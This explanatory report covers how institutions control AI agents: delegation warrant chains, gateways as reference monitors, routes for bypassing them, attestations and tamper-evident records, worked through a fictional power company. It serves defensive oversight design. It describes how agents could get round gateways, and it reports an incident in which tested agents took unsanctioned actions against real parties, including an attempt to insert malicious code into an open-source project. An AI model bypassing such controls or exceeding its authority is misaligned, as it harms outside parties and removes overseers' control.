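- **Time.** The child expires no later than its parent and has no earlier issue date.
- **Capability.** The child permits no tool that the parent doesn't, and its limits on arguments are at least as strict.
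- **Linkage.** The child contains a hash of its parent.
- **Possession.** Whoever presents the chain proves control of the private key for the last warrant.

The linkage condition is needed because an agent can hold two warrants at once. Suppose it has one for storm repairs and one for routine maintenance, both covering line 15, and it derives a child warrant from the storm warrant. Without the hash, someone could present the child as a descendant of the maintenance warrant and pass the other checks. The action would then appear in the records under the wrong job.

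Niyikiza calls the capability condition the novel one. Software usually can't list every call that each warrant permits, because there may be infinitely many, so it compares the warrants' limits. For example, "up to 60 minutes" fits inside "up to 120 minutes". If the rules can't establish that one limit fits inside another, the gateway must refuse, so a child warrant that allows "any line except 20" fails against a parent that lists lines 14, 15 and 16. An automated search found no way around the condition in cases with up to 8 constraints and 8 values, but the formal verification is unfinished.

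The gateway checks a chain in eight steps and refuses the request at the first failure:

1. Confirm that the chain isn't empty.
2. Check that no warrant is too large, that the whole chain isn't either, and that no warrant appears twice.
3. Check the root warrant: its signature against a key the gateway already trusts, its dates, its required fields, a depth of zero and no parent.
4. For each parent and child in turn, check the child's signature and the conditions on authority, depth, time, capability and linkage.
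5. Confirm that the number of warrants equals the last one's depth plus one.
6. Compare the requested tool and arguments with the limits in the last warrant.
7. Check the agent's signature on this exact request, and that the agent made it recently (Niyikiza recommends within 30 seconds).
8. Permit the action.

None of these steps needs a network connection, which would suit a substation cut off by a storm. However, a gateway needs a record of past requests to stop someone from replaying a captured one, and Niyikiza requires such a record for any action with side effects.

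### A chain with one bad link

Suppose the fictional company grants a storm warrant to a coordinating agent. The coordinator passes part of the job to a planning agent, which passes part of that to a switching agent.

| | Coordinator's warrant | Planner's warrant | Switcher's warrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed by | The company's network office | Coordinator | Planner |
| Lines it may open | 14, 15, 16, 17, 18, 19 | 14, 15, 16 | 15, 17 |
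| Longest outage per line | 240 minutes | 120 minutes | 60 minutes |
| May read alarms | Yes | Yes | No |
| Issued | 08:00 | 09:00 | 09:30 |
| Expires | 20:00 | 13:00 | 10:00 |
| Depth (maximum 2) | 0 | 1 | 2 |

At 09:40 the switcher asks to open line 15 for 45 minutes. The planner's warrant fits inside the coordinator's in every row, but the switcher's warrant doesn't fit inside the planner's because it covers line 17. The planner had no authority over that line and couldn't pass it on. The gateway refuses the request at step 4.

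It makes no difference that the coordinator's warrant includes line 17, or that the switcher asked only for line 15, which all three warrants cover. A planner that grants authority it doesn't have is either faulty or under someone else's control, and the company should find out which before anything the planner signed takes effect.

If the planner issues a new warrant for line 15 alone and changes nothing else, the same request passes. A request for 90 minutes fails at step 6, and any request after 10:00 fails at step 4.

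A valid chain doesn't limit how often an agent acts. Niyikiza acknowledges that an agent can overuse a permitted tool without breaking any rule. Quotas help, but delegation weakens them. Suppose one of the fictional company's payment agents has a daily quota of 10,000 dollars and derives three warrants, each with the same quota. None of the three is wider than its parent, but together they allow 30,000 dollars a day. Asor (2026), in *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains*, leaves the number of child warrants to the systems that issue them, and Racioppi lists how quotas interact with delegation as an open problem. The company could count all the payments against the root warrant, but its gateways would then have to share a running total and could no longer work in isolation.

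Another objection, which Neil (2026) raised on the OAuth mailing list, is that parent warrants remain valid after an agent derives narrower ones from them. The switcher could therefore try to send the coordinator's warrant back up the chain. A gateway would refuse it because the switcher lacks the coordinator's private key, but another agent might accept it if that agent doesn't require proof that the sender holds the matching private key.

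### Receipts, mandates and delegation servers

Niyikiza's design is an Internet-Draft, a proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Internet-Drafts lapse after six months unless updated, and the IETF lists Niyikiza's as an individual submission that expires on 17 December 2026. Asor's draft is closely related and is intended to converge with it, and Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose another chain of this kind in *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization*. Niyikiza and Nelson also have commercial interests, since each draft describes software from its author's company. A buyer should be wary of any supplier that cites these documents to claim that its product complies with an IETF standard for agent warrants.

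Nelson's delegation receipts address a different worry, that the firm running an agent may instruct it to do something the user did not agree to. The firm shows the user its instructions together with the proposed permissions, prohibitions and time window. The user signs a receipt that includes a hash of the instructions. The receipt then goes into an append-only log, which accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. The agent may not start until the log has confirmed the entry. If the firm later changes the instructions, they no longer match the hash in the receipt.

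The strength of this design is that nobody can write the authorisation after seeing what the agent did. The checking is weaker, because Nelson has the agent itself run the checks before each action, and a dishonest firm could build an agent that skips them. The checks would be more reliable at a gateway run by someone other than the firm.

Nelson's rule on narrowing is stricter than Niyikiza's in one way, because a child receipt must permit strictly less than its parent. Nelson also limits a chain to three handovers by default. However, its check compares a receipt only with its immediate parent. Suppose a compromised planner signs itself a receipt that is too wide, never uses it, and derives a child from it. The child passes because it is narrower than its parent, even though it permits more than the user signed. Niyikiza's check would catch this because it examines every link.

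When the fictional company runs its own agents, it is both the user and the firm, so receipts would help it most where a contractor runs the agents. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), another Internet-Draft, deals with approvals inside an organisation.

Racioppi's Mandato places a checkpoint between agents and their tools, and no action passes without a signed mandate. No AI model takes part in the decision. An official can approve a refused action afterwards, which adds a new signed record and leaves the old one in place. The legal framing may appeal to public bodies, where officials already must sign for the authority they delegate. Racioppi points to an Italian municipal system in which rules learned by software take effect only after a formal administrative act. Mandato is still under construction, and Racioppi reports no test results. It is also unsettled whether a court would treat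 a signed mandate as a legal act of delegation.

An online delegation server takes part every time one agent passes authority to another. Sweeney (2026), in *Credential Delegation for AI Agents*, describes one that keeps the underlying passwords and tokens away from the agents, asks for consent before delegating, and can withdraw a warrant and all its descendants at once. *DAAP* (2026) adds spending limits. A server records the current state of every chain it has issued, whereas an isolated gateway must rely on the warrants' contents. But agents can't obtain new authority when the server is down.

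Asor calls offline chains and online servers "halves of one design", and an institution can use both. The fictional company might require a server for payments, which already need a connection to the bank, and allow offline chains for a few switching jobs in storms. Asor requires the gateway to check the signatures and limits in any chain it receives, even when the institution uses a server.

### Two lookups

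"Warrant visibility" has no settled definition. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) defines visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom certain agents are used. Kolt (2026) makes visibility one of three principles for governing agents, along with inclusivity and liability. Warrant visibility is narrower. It concerns permissions, and an institution can test it with two lookups.

The first starts from an action and finds its warrant. This requires the gateway to record the whole chain, or its hash, when it permits the action. Nelson's action records include the hash of the receipt, and Racioppi's identify the exact mandates and versions and the result of each check. Versions matter because an institution can change what an action means. In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026), customers can define actions such as "refund an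 order", so the system keeps every old definition and links each record to the one in force at the time.

The link between request and warrant also has to be hard to forge. Bucci and colleagues describe a system that signed the permission and the request separately. An attacker took a valid permission and attached a different request to it. The designers fixed this by putting one signature over both.

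The second lookup takes a time *t* and finds every warrant live at *t*. A warrant is live at *t* if its issuer had granted it by then, it had not expired or been withdrawn, and the same is true of every warrant above it in the chain. The institution has to keep expired warrants and the times of withdrawals, or it can do this lookup only for the present.

Offline delegation makes this lookup harder. Under Niyikiza's design, the original issuer doesn't need to track the warrants that agents derive from its own. Suppose each of the fictional company's 20 agents holds one root warrant and derives three more for helper agents. There are then 80 live warrants, but the company's register shows only 20. Because of attenuation, those 20 show the widest range of actions that all 80 could permit, but they don't show who holds that authority, which an engineer needs to know when a helper agent misbehaves.

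The gateways could report each chain they see, but that reveals a derived warrant only once an agent has used it. To get a complete list, the company would have to make its gateways refuse any warrant that isn't in the register. Nelson's log and Sweeney's server can both supply such a list. A sensible compromise is to require registration for all but a short list of offline jobs, and to forbid further delegation in those jobs.

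### Who should see which warrants

For the fictional company, a reasonable way to divide access to the two lookups would be:

| | From an action to its warrant | From a moment to all live warrants |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator on shift** | Any recent action, with the full chain and its limits | Everything live now, with the name of someone who can withdraw each warrant |
| **Examiner** | Any action in the period, with signatures and the list of who controls each key | Any past moment, including warrants that agents never used |
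| **Affected person** | The action that affected her: the responsible office, the purpose, the kind of decision the agent may take and how to challenge it | A public summary of how many warrants exist and what kinds of work they cover |

Some people would argue for publishing the whole register. Customers and journalists might notice a reckless warrant that the examiner missed, and keeping limits secret gives little protection against staff who already know them.

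However, a list of the lines each agent may open would show an attacker which agent to target. If fraudsters knew that payments under $5,000 needed no approval, they would send invoices for $4,900. Niyikiza notes that warrants are signed but not encrypted, so anyone who obtains a chain can read how the agents divide their work and what limits apply. Niyikiza therefore advises institutions to disclose chains only to those who need to check them.

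The security argument seems stronger for a power grid's live limits, but it doesn't justify hiding those limits from the examiner or hiding a warrant's existence from the person it affected. The company can publish an evidence commitment to the full register each day, so it can't later show the examiner an edited version. It could also publish some warrants after they expire, although this helps less with payment limits, which tend to stay the same from one warrant to the next.

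Racioppi stores hashes in place of sensitive values in the log, so that the company can reveal a value later if it has to. A plain hash wouldn't hide a line number, though, because there are few enough possibilities to try them all. The company should add a long random value to each number before hashing it, and keep the random value secret until disclosure.

### Unregistered agents, empty limits and absent authors

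Even when both lookups work perfectly, they can miss an agent that nobody registered. Oswal and Cadeddu argue that finding agents has to come before any other control, because identity checks, permissions and logs all depend on the agent identifying itself. Anyone with access to an AI service can create an agent, and the agents that most need supervision are the least likely to be registered.

They compare several incomplete sources, such as program code, the list of running software and the list of issued credentials. An agent that exists in code but never runs isn't a problem, but a running program that holds a credential and appears in no code is a serious one. If the fictional company's register lists 20 agents but 23 programs hold credentials for its AI services, the company has to explain the other three.

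Borrowed credentials are harder to find. When an agent uses an employee's password, every log records its actions as hers. The company would have to look for indirect signs, such as an account that is active at four in the morning or issues requests faster than anyone can type.

Refused requests are another source. When an agent attempts an action that no one has defined, the system Oswal and Cadeddu describe blocks the action and tells an operator. It stores the names of the arguments but never their values, because nobody has yet decided which values are safe to keep. It also keeps only one row per type of action, so that an agent stuck in a loop can't fill the table with retries. This part is running in private pilots. The scanner that searches for unknown agents exists only as a separate tool, and Oswal and Cadeddu report no measurements of how many agents either method finds.

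A warrant can be valid and still constrain nothing. Niyikiza's format allows a warrant to grant a tool with no limits on its arguments, and a chain of three such warrants passes every check. Attenuation guarantees that a child warrant is no wider than its parent, but not that the parent was narrow. Nelson's stricter rule doesn't solve this, because an agent could satisfy it by dropping one trivial permission.

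Bucci and colleagues think the most common failure of this kind is granting too much permission at the start, though they give no figures. They suggest one cause is that people grant broad authority just to stop the interruptions from a system that requires approval for everything.

One way to detect an overly broad warrant is to compare what it permits with what the agent has done. If a switching agent may open any of 400 lines and opened 12 of them last quarter, it used 3% of its permission. The gap may be legitimate, since a warrant for storms has to cover lines that rarely fail, but someone should have to justify the other 388. Nelson proposes gathering this evidence beforehand. The agent attempts the job in a sandbox, a closed test environment with no real access, and the software records everything the agent tries to reach. The user then approves a list based on that record. The record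 covers only what the agent tried during the test, so an agent tested on a mild storm may lack permissions it needs in a severe one.

A warrant that was narrow enough when issued can later become too broad. Bucci and colleagues use the term "ghost execution" for when an agent keeps acting under valid credentials after its job is over. For example, if a storm warrant has another week to run after the storm has passed and the crews have gone home, the gateway will still allow the agent to act under it.

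Finally, the person who granted the authority may no longer be able to change it. Bucci and colleagues use the term "subject agency state" for whether the person behind a grant can still redirect or revoke it when the agent acts. They list five states (normal, temporarily unavailable, impaired, unresponsive and permanently incapacitated) and want gateways to take the current state into account. They mostly have private individuals in mind, such as an elderly person whose agent pays the bills. They suggest inferring the state from how someone responds and behaves, but that would mean monitoring people closely. They also leave open who has the authority to declare someone impaired.

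An institution faces a simpler version of the problem when its managers resign, change jobs or fall ill, so the choice of signing key matters a great deal. Nelson lets the firm that runs an agent revoke a receipt, but revoking it together with all its descendants requires the user's own key. If that user has left and the company has destroyed her key, as it should, nobody can do this. Racioppi avoids this by having an office rather than a named person issue the mandate, and by letting a supervising role revoke it.

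The fictional company could do the same, while recording who used the office's key each time. It could also check the issuers of all live warrants against its staff directory every night. If the check found that a manager who left in the spring had signed two of the 20 root warrants, her successor would have to reissue them in the office's name or let them lapse.

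## Checking each action at the point where it takes effect

A warrant limits an agent only if the agent can't act without one. Gateways perform all the checks on a chain of warrants, so the fictional company has to show an examiner that its 8 gateways decide correctly and that no action takes effect without going through one.

### The gateway as a reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) calls this checkpoint a reference monitor. Each time a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the requesting program may do. The US Air Force, which commissioned the study, wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, so Anderson's panel had to assume that some users would be hostile. The panel required that nobody be able to tamper with the monitor, that it run on every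 attempt, and that it be small enough to test completely.

Commercial computers of the time failed these requirements. On one Honeywell machine, the hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but suspended that check whenever the operating system did something on the user's behalf. The operating system and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test fully. An institution that puts an AI model inside its gateway to judge requests has a similar problem, because nobody can test a large model completely.

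Complete mediation is the requirement that the system always invoke the check. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) traces the principle to Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) and adds that mediation is complete only if the agent cannot act without going through the check. It counts every process that runs for the agent as part of the agent, including the model, the code that drives the model and any program either of them starts. Mediation is incomplete if a gateway checks the model's requests but not those from a script the model wrote.

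Anderson points out that any program allowed to skip the check becomes part of the security mechanism, so it must itself be tamper-proof and fully tested. If the fictional company kept an emergency script for opening breakers directly if the gateways fail, it would have to protect and test that script as carefully as the gateways.

Published gateway designs tend to assume complete mediation. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) offers guarantees that hold however badly the agent behaves, but only if every effect reaches the monitor before it happens. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) likewise leaves blocking other routes to whoever installs the system. A company that buys a gateway with a mathematical guarantee must still produce its own evidence that its agents cannot bypass it.

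### Looking for ways around the gateway

The first step is an inventory of every kind of effect and every route to it. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) groups effects into families, such as files, network requests and code repositories, and gives each family a bypass check. For the fictional company, the inventory might begin like this:

| Effect | Route through the gateway | Other routes to look for | Attempt that must fail |
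|---|---|---|---|
| Switching a line | Command signed with the gateway's key | Maintenance ports, the equipment supplier's remote login | A harmless test command from the agent's computer straight to the line's controller |
| Paying a supplier | Request sent to the bank by the gateway | The bank's website, stored card numbers | A login to the bank from the agent's computer with an old password |
| Releasing software | Release carried out by the gateway | Employees' access tokens, scripts that run automatically after a merge | A harmless marked file sent straight to the live server |

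The company can close these routes by having the controllers and the bank accept only the gateway's credentials, and by giving the agent no credentials that work anywhere except the gateway. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) describes two ways to confine the agent. The first is a scanner that searches program code for direct calls to tools. It misses calls that a program constructs while running and anything inside third-party software, so it mainly catches accidental bypasses. The second, stronger measure is to have the operating system refuse every network connection from the agent's tools except the one to the gateway. In the paper's test, connections to other addresses failed and the connection to the gateway worked.

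An open internet connection is the widest route, because no inventory can list everything an agent might reach through it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring agents' hacking abilities on simulated networks. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project, and a human maintainer rejected it. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

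None of these agents broke out of its test environment. In the opinion article *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, Bhushan (2026) calls such cases authority failures, meaning that the agent could do more than its task authorised. Bhushan contrasts them with containment failures, such as the OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face the same month.

Other institutions can't use 10 in 122 as a general rate. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 9 of the 10 runs, out of 43 in which AISI tested it, and one agent took most of the 19 actions in a single sustained effort. Some faulty task instructions also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules, though agents sometimes overstepped even with correct instructions. AISI doesn't yet know when the agents understood that their actions were real. The incident does show that an agent with more access than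 authority can cause trouble without defeating any security control. AISI's general security monitoring raised the alarm three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute resumed most of its evaluations after tightening internet controls and introducing live monitoring.

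An inventory covers only the routes that someone thought of. Reconciliation with outside records can reveal others, but comparing totals isn't enough, because failed commands can offset operations that came through an unlisted route. Suppose in one week the fictional company's gateways release 512 switching commands, staff carry out 130 operations by hand, and counters on the equipment show 640 operations. Since 512 + 130 = 642, it looks as though two commands failed. When the company matches the records one by one, it finds that three commands failed and that one line opened without any command from a gateway or an employee.

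Software can do this matching continuously. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a prototype that compares its own authorisation records with its cloud provider's log. However, matching finds a bypass only after the action has taken effect.

### Evidence from independent sources

A gateway that checks only the warrant can establish that an agent is allowed to open line 15, but not that opening it now is safe. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) bases a solution on how institutions govern professionals. A doctor in the United States who prescribes a controlled drug needs a verified patient record, a clearance for drug interactions and a valid registration with the Drug Enforcement Administration. The system controls the prescription by requiring this evidence, without regulating the doctor's reasoning.

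Salfeld-Nebgen applies the same pattern to agents, with a central hub as the gateway:

1. The agent declares its intent to take a particular action. The hub replies with a random identifier for this request and a list of the attestations it needs.
2. The agent contacts each source on the list. Each source checks one condition and signs the result together with the identifier. The agent carries the attestations but can't forge them, because it doesn't have the sources' keys.
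3. Each attestation includes an expiry time inside the signed part, and the hub refuses it after that time.
4. The hub applies a fixed policy to the attested facts. The same facts always produce the same decision, and the hub denies anything that the policy doesn't permit.
5. If the policy permits the action, the hub either carries it out or gives the agent a narrow permission for it. The hub then logs the decision with all the evidence, so that an examiner can repeat the calculation later.

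In one of Salfeld-Nebgen's examples, an agent tries to release new code to a live service. The evidence comes from the automated test pipeline, the code-review system and a security scanner. The policy requires that the tests passed and covered at least 80% of the code, that at least two reviewers approved the code and left no comments unresolved, and that the scanner found no critical or high-severity vulnerabilities.

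In the example, the tests pass with 94.2% coverage. Suppose also that two reviewers approved the code without outstanding comments and the scan is clean. The hub checks the signatures against keys it already holds, then confirms that no attestation is missing or expired and that each carries this request's identifier. After these checks, it combines the facts and applies the policy, which permits the release. If the agent instead submits a clean scan from last week's release, the hub refuses it because the identifier is wrong. If this week's scan shows one high-severity vulnerability, the evidence is valid but the policy denies the release.

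In the example, neither the sample test result nor the policy specifies which version of the code the pipeline tested, so an agent could have one version tested and release another. To prevent this, the declared intent should include a hash of the code, and each source should attest to that exact version.

### A switching request

The same method works for the fictional company's switching agent, which at 09:40 asks to open line 15 for 45 minutes under a valid warrant. The company's policy for such requests requires four attestations:

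| Source | Attested fact | Policy requires | Valid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream grid operator | No conflicting work on the high-voltage side | No conflicting work | 10 minutes |
| Load calculation | Busiest remaining line would carry 82% of its rated load | 90% or less | 2 minutes |
| Customer register | No homes with medical equipment would lose power | None | 15 minutes |
| Control-room roster | A named engineer has agreed to close the line again | A named engineer | 10 minutes |

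The company needs the last attestation because the agent's warrant expires at 10:00, before the outage ends. All four attestations carry the identifier of a request to open line 15 for 45 minutes, so the agent can't use them for line 16 or for a longer outage.

The load calculation arrives at 09:40:15 and expires at 09:42:15. If the engineer agrees at 09:41:30, all requirements are met and the hub opens the line. If she takes until 09:43, the calculation has expired and the agent must request another. By then demand may have risen, and a new result of 93% would stop the action. The agent can save time by requesting the shortest-lived attestation last.

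The four signatures add little protection if one administrator controls all four keys. One source, the upstream grid operator, is a separate organisation, but the other three belong to the company. The company should at least have different teams run them on different computers.

Collecting attestations also takes time and engineering work. If each of the fictional company's 2,000 daily actions needed four attestations, it would have to collect 8,000 a day. Limiting them to the 60 actions that need human approval would reduce that to 240. Salfeld-Nebgen recommends the method for high-stakes actions rather than routine ones, and leaves the institution to decide which actions are high-stakes. The published software is a proof of concept, and Salfeld-Nebgen reports no measurements of how well it works.

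### Showing which software is running

An examiner also needs to know that each gateway is running the software the company tested. An administrator's signed statement could be mistaken or dishonest, so in remote attestation the machine itself produces the evidence, using a key that its administrators shouldn't be able to extract.

The IETF calls the three roles attester, verifier and relying party. The attester, here a gateway, reports on itself. The verifier compares the report with the expected values, and the relying party acts on the result. The fictional company could hire an outside security firm as verifier and set its line controllers, as relying parties, to refuse commands from any gateway that hasn't recently passed verification.

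The report describes the machine's measured state. When the gateway starts, each program hashes the next one before running it, and a security chip combines the hashes into a single running value:

new value = H(old value ‖ H(next program)),

where H is a hash function and ‖ means joining two values end to end. Software can add to the running value but can't set it to a number of its choice. The final value therefore depends on every program in the sequence, and if someone replaces one of them, the result no longer matches what the verifier expects.

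The verifier must also check that the report is fresh, since an attacker could save a good report and present it after changing the software. The verifier sends the gateway a new random number, and the chip signs that number together with the measured state. A saved report fails because it contains an older number. The chip's manufacturer certifies the signing key, which shows that the report came from a genuine chip.

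A successful check is good evidence of which programs started and on which device, but it doesn't show that they behave well. If the approved version has a bug that lets expired warrants through, the gateway will still pass every check. A measurement taken at start-up also won't change if an attacker takes over a program while it is running. Attestation reveals even less about an agent. A matching hash can show that the supplier hasn't replaced the model, but nobody can predict from the hash what the model will do.

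Some processors also seal off parts of their memory, called trusted execution environments, even from the machine's administrators. These environments can attest to the software inside them. In 2025 academic researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat this protection on Intel and AMD processors with inexpensive equipment. In some cases they recovered signing keys, which would let an attacker produce valid attestations for software running outside a protected environment. Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. In January 2026 researchers published a flaw in AMD processors that an attacker could exploit with control of the host machine but no physical access, and AMD issued fixes.

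The physical attacks matter most when the suspected party is the operator, because the operator has physical access to the servers. For the fictional company, attestation from its own machines is good evidence that a remote intruder or a careless update hasn't changed the software, but weak evidence that its own managers haven't. Evidence from a gateway in another firm's data centre would be stronger, as long as the company's staff couldn't get to the machine.

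### Certificates, recorded justifications and zero-knowledge proofs

Researchers have proposed several ways to turn a decision into a permission that someone can check later. In certificate-bound admission, which He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*, describe, the agent has no credentials of its own and can only propose an action. Software turns the proposal into a precise contract that includes the target, the conditions and a plan for undoing the change. It then calculates a consequence score,

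R = αB + βP + γD + δI + ηU,

where B is how much the action could affect, P the extra privileges it needs, D the sensitivity of the data, I how hard it is to reverse and U the uncertainty. The Greek letters are weights that engineers set by replaying past incidents. Low-scoring actions need only a policy check, while high-scoring ones also need automated reviewers and human signatures. A weighted sum can underrate an action that is irreversible but small in every other respect, so an institution should also have fixed rules for such actions. He and Yu's scheme includes a class of actions that agents may never take, such as deleting audit logs.

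If the proposal passes, the system issues a signed certificate that covers the contract, the policy version and a hash of the evidence. A separate program, the broker, checks the certificate again immediately before acting. It confirms that nobody has withdrawn the authority and that the state of the target hasn't drifted too far from the evidence.

He and Yu tested a prototype on a single workstation with simulated targets, running each of 500 contracts five times. The broker's check typically took 0.15 milliseconds. The system wrongly admitted unsafe actions at a rate of 0.4%, which is about 10 of the 2,500 attempts if the rate covers all of them. At the same rate, the fictional company would admit 8 unsafe actions a day, although its mix of actions would be different.

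He and Yu's *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* describes proof-derived authorisation, which relies on a "justification proof", a structured record rather than a mathematical proof. The record sets out the proposed change, the system state and policy consulted, the risk, and the most authority that approval could grant. Several evaluators examine the same record, and each signs a vote. The system approves the action if enough evaluators agree, too few object to block it, and nobody with a veto refuses. It then creates a temporary credential for that action only. The prototype has 7 evaluators and requires 3 approvals for low-risk changes and 4 for high-risk ones.

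He and Yu tested this prototype on 10,000 synthetic requests, 2,400 of them unsafe. It blocked or escalated all 2,400, whereas a simple policy check let 336 through. They also tested the system with parts removed. With only one evaluator, 61 of 200 cases with malformed evaluator output would have gone ahead. Without the temporary credentials, all 300 attempts to exceed an approved action would have succeeded.

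These are strong results, but He and Yu chose both the unsafe requests and the rules for catching them. They also assumed that every action passes through the system. They acknowledge that evaluators that share a data source can all make the same mistake. Both work at OpenKedge.io, and the prototype builds on their earlier OpenKedge design.

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the private facts behind it. The fictional company could use one to show the upstream grid operator that a switching request meets its policy, without disclosing which lines supply hospitals. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, define a valid authorisation as one that satisfies four conditions together:

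the right agent ∧ this exact request ∧ this context ∧ the policy satisfied.

The symbol ∧ means "and". If a proof omitted the first condition, another agent could reuse it, and if it omitted the second, the same agent could use it for a different request.

The researchers' prototype ties each proof to one agent and one committed plan, and it checks the plan against a policy written into the calculation. The gateway separately rejects reused proofs. Preparing, generating and verifying a proof took about 0.72 seconds in total, so 2,000 proofs a day would take about 24 minutes of computing. The prototype doesn't yet tie the proof to the context, and its cryptographic circuit hasn't had an independent audit.

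Even a finished version would leave a larger gap. A valid proof shows that the request it covers meets the policy, but not that the action the agent then takes is the one in the request. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández conclude that evidence such as remote attestation or signed receipts is also needed at the moment of execution.

| Design | Demonstrated | Proposed or assumed |
|---|---|---|
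| Certificate-bound admission | Fast checks and a 0.4% rate of unsafe admissions on one workstation | Performance on live systems; no route around the broker |
| Proof-derived authorisation | All 2,400 unsafe synthetic requests blocked or escalated | Equal success on unfamiliar requests; no route around the system |
| Zero-knowledge authorisation | Proofs tied to one agent and one plan, in under a second | Proofs tied to the context; a link between the proof and the action taken |

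The zero-knowledge design would add little inside the fictional company because its gateways already have access to the private facts. The company would do better to adopt the broker's last-minute check and the single-use credentials, and to consider zero-knowledge proofs only for outsiders who shouldn't see those facts.

### When every check passes and the result is still bad

A source can sign a false statement. If a clerk hasn't entered last week's forms, the fictional company's customer register may attest that nobody on line 15 has medical equipment at home when someone does. The signature would be valid and the hub would apply the policy correctly, but someone would lose power to a ventilator. Signed false evidence is among the risks that He and Yu say certificates don't remove.

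Adding conditions to the policy doesn't make any one fact more reliable. If each of the four sources is wrong 1% of the time, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong about a given request is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%. A second source for the same fact helps. If the company also consulted a health authority's list, and that list was independently wrong 1% of the time, both would be wrong for about one request in 10,000. The benefit disappears if the authority copies its list from the company.

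A fact can also stop being true between the check and the action, which engineers call the time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Suppose the load on the remaining lines rises past the limit about three times a day, or once every 480 minutes. The chance that this happens within a 2-minute validity period is roughly 2/480, or 0.4%, and within a 15-minute period it is about 3%. Expiry times shorten the gap and a last-minute check shortens it further, but neither eliminates it. For switching, the company could put the final check in the equipment itself, with a relay that blocks the line from opening if the current is too high at that instant.

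Some software can avoid the problem by holding back the effect. *Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor that applies an agent's file changes to a copy only the agent can see, and commits them after approval. That would suit software updates. But an effect on an outside party, such as a payment, becomes irreversible once the system sends it, so the monitor has to decide before then.

Permitted steps can also add up to a forbidden result. Suppose two of the fictional company's agents ask different gateways to open lines 14 and 15 within the same minute. Each load calculation treats the other line as closed and puts the busiest remaining line at 82% of its rated load. With both lines open, that line would carry 110%. The company can prevent this by letting only one switching request at a time proceed in each area and recalculating the loads before the next.

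Slower sequences of actions are harder to catch. An agent might cut off the same street six times in a day for 45 minutes each time, with every cutoff inside its 60-minute limit. The gateway can detect this pattern only if it keeps a record of earlier actions. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) argues for observing every step of an agent's work, including steps that nobody would block, because later decisions may depend on those steps.

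The company can't check every combination of its 2,000 daily actions, which form almost 2 million pairs and about 1.3 billion groups of three. It is more practical to write rules about results, such as a maximum number of minutes without power per street per day, and have the gateway calculate whether the next action would break one. These rules work in whatever order the steps come, but they cover only bad results that someone has foreseen.

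Salfeld-Nebgen accepts that an agent could still reach a harmful goal through steps that are each legitimate, much as a doctor can write a properly documented prescription for an improper purpose. As a remedy, Salfeld-Nebgen suggests that people review new or unusual patterns of requests.

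## Committing to records so that changes show

Anyone who searches last month's requests for unusual patterns relies on last month's records, and the people who keep those records may have reasons to change them. An evidence commitment exposes such a change. For a single record, it works like this:

1. The company joins the record *r* to a long random value *s* and hashes the result: c = H(r ‖ s).
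2. It deposits c with an outsider, who notes the date. The record and the random value stay private.
3. When a dispute arises months later, the company reveals *r* and *s*. The examiner repeats the calculation and compares the answer with c.

Cryptographers want a commitment to be binding, meaning that the company can't find a second record that fits c. They also want it to be hiding, meaning that c doesn't reveal the record before the company discloses it, which is the purpose of the random value.

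A match shows that the record existed by the date of the deposit and hasn't changed since. The record may still have been false from the start.

The fictional company would need 2,000 deposits a day to protect its records one by one. A hash chain reduces that to one. Each link combines the previous link with the next record's commitment,

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ cₙ),

so the latest link depends on every record before it, and the company deposits only that. As with a single hash, the protection depends on an outsider holding a copy.

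Checking a chain is quick. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, built a chain for recording the actions of coding agents, and their software checked about 126,000 entries a second. At that speed, checking a year of the fictional company's records, 730,000 in all, would take about six seconds. But an outsider who wants to check one record against the latest link needs the commitment for every later record. For a record from the middle of the year, that is 365,000 values of 32 bytes each, or almost 12 megabytes.

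### A four-record tree by hand

A Merkle tree makes that proof much smaller. It hashes the records in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one value, the root, is left.

Real hashes are too long to calculate by hand, so this example uses a toy hash. The toy hash of a record *r* is the last two digits of 7r + 3, and the toy hash of a pair *a* and *b* is the last two digits of 3a + 7b. The four records are the number of minutes that each of four lines was open.

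| | Record 1 | Record 2 | Record 3 | Record 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 45 | 60 | 30 | 20 |
| Hash of the record | 18 | 23 | 13 | 43 |

The first pair gives 3 × 18 + 7 × 23 = 215, so its hash is 15. The second gives 3 × 13 + 7 × 43 = 340, so its hash is 40. The two hashes give 3 × 15 + 7 × 40 = 325, so the root is 25.

If someone later changes record 3 from 30 minutes to 90, its hash becomes 33, the second pair's hash becomes 00 and the root becomes 45. Anyone who kept the old root will notice. (The toy hash would be useless in practice, because a record of 130 minutes has the same hash as one of 30. With SHA-256, nobody can feasibly find such a pair.)

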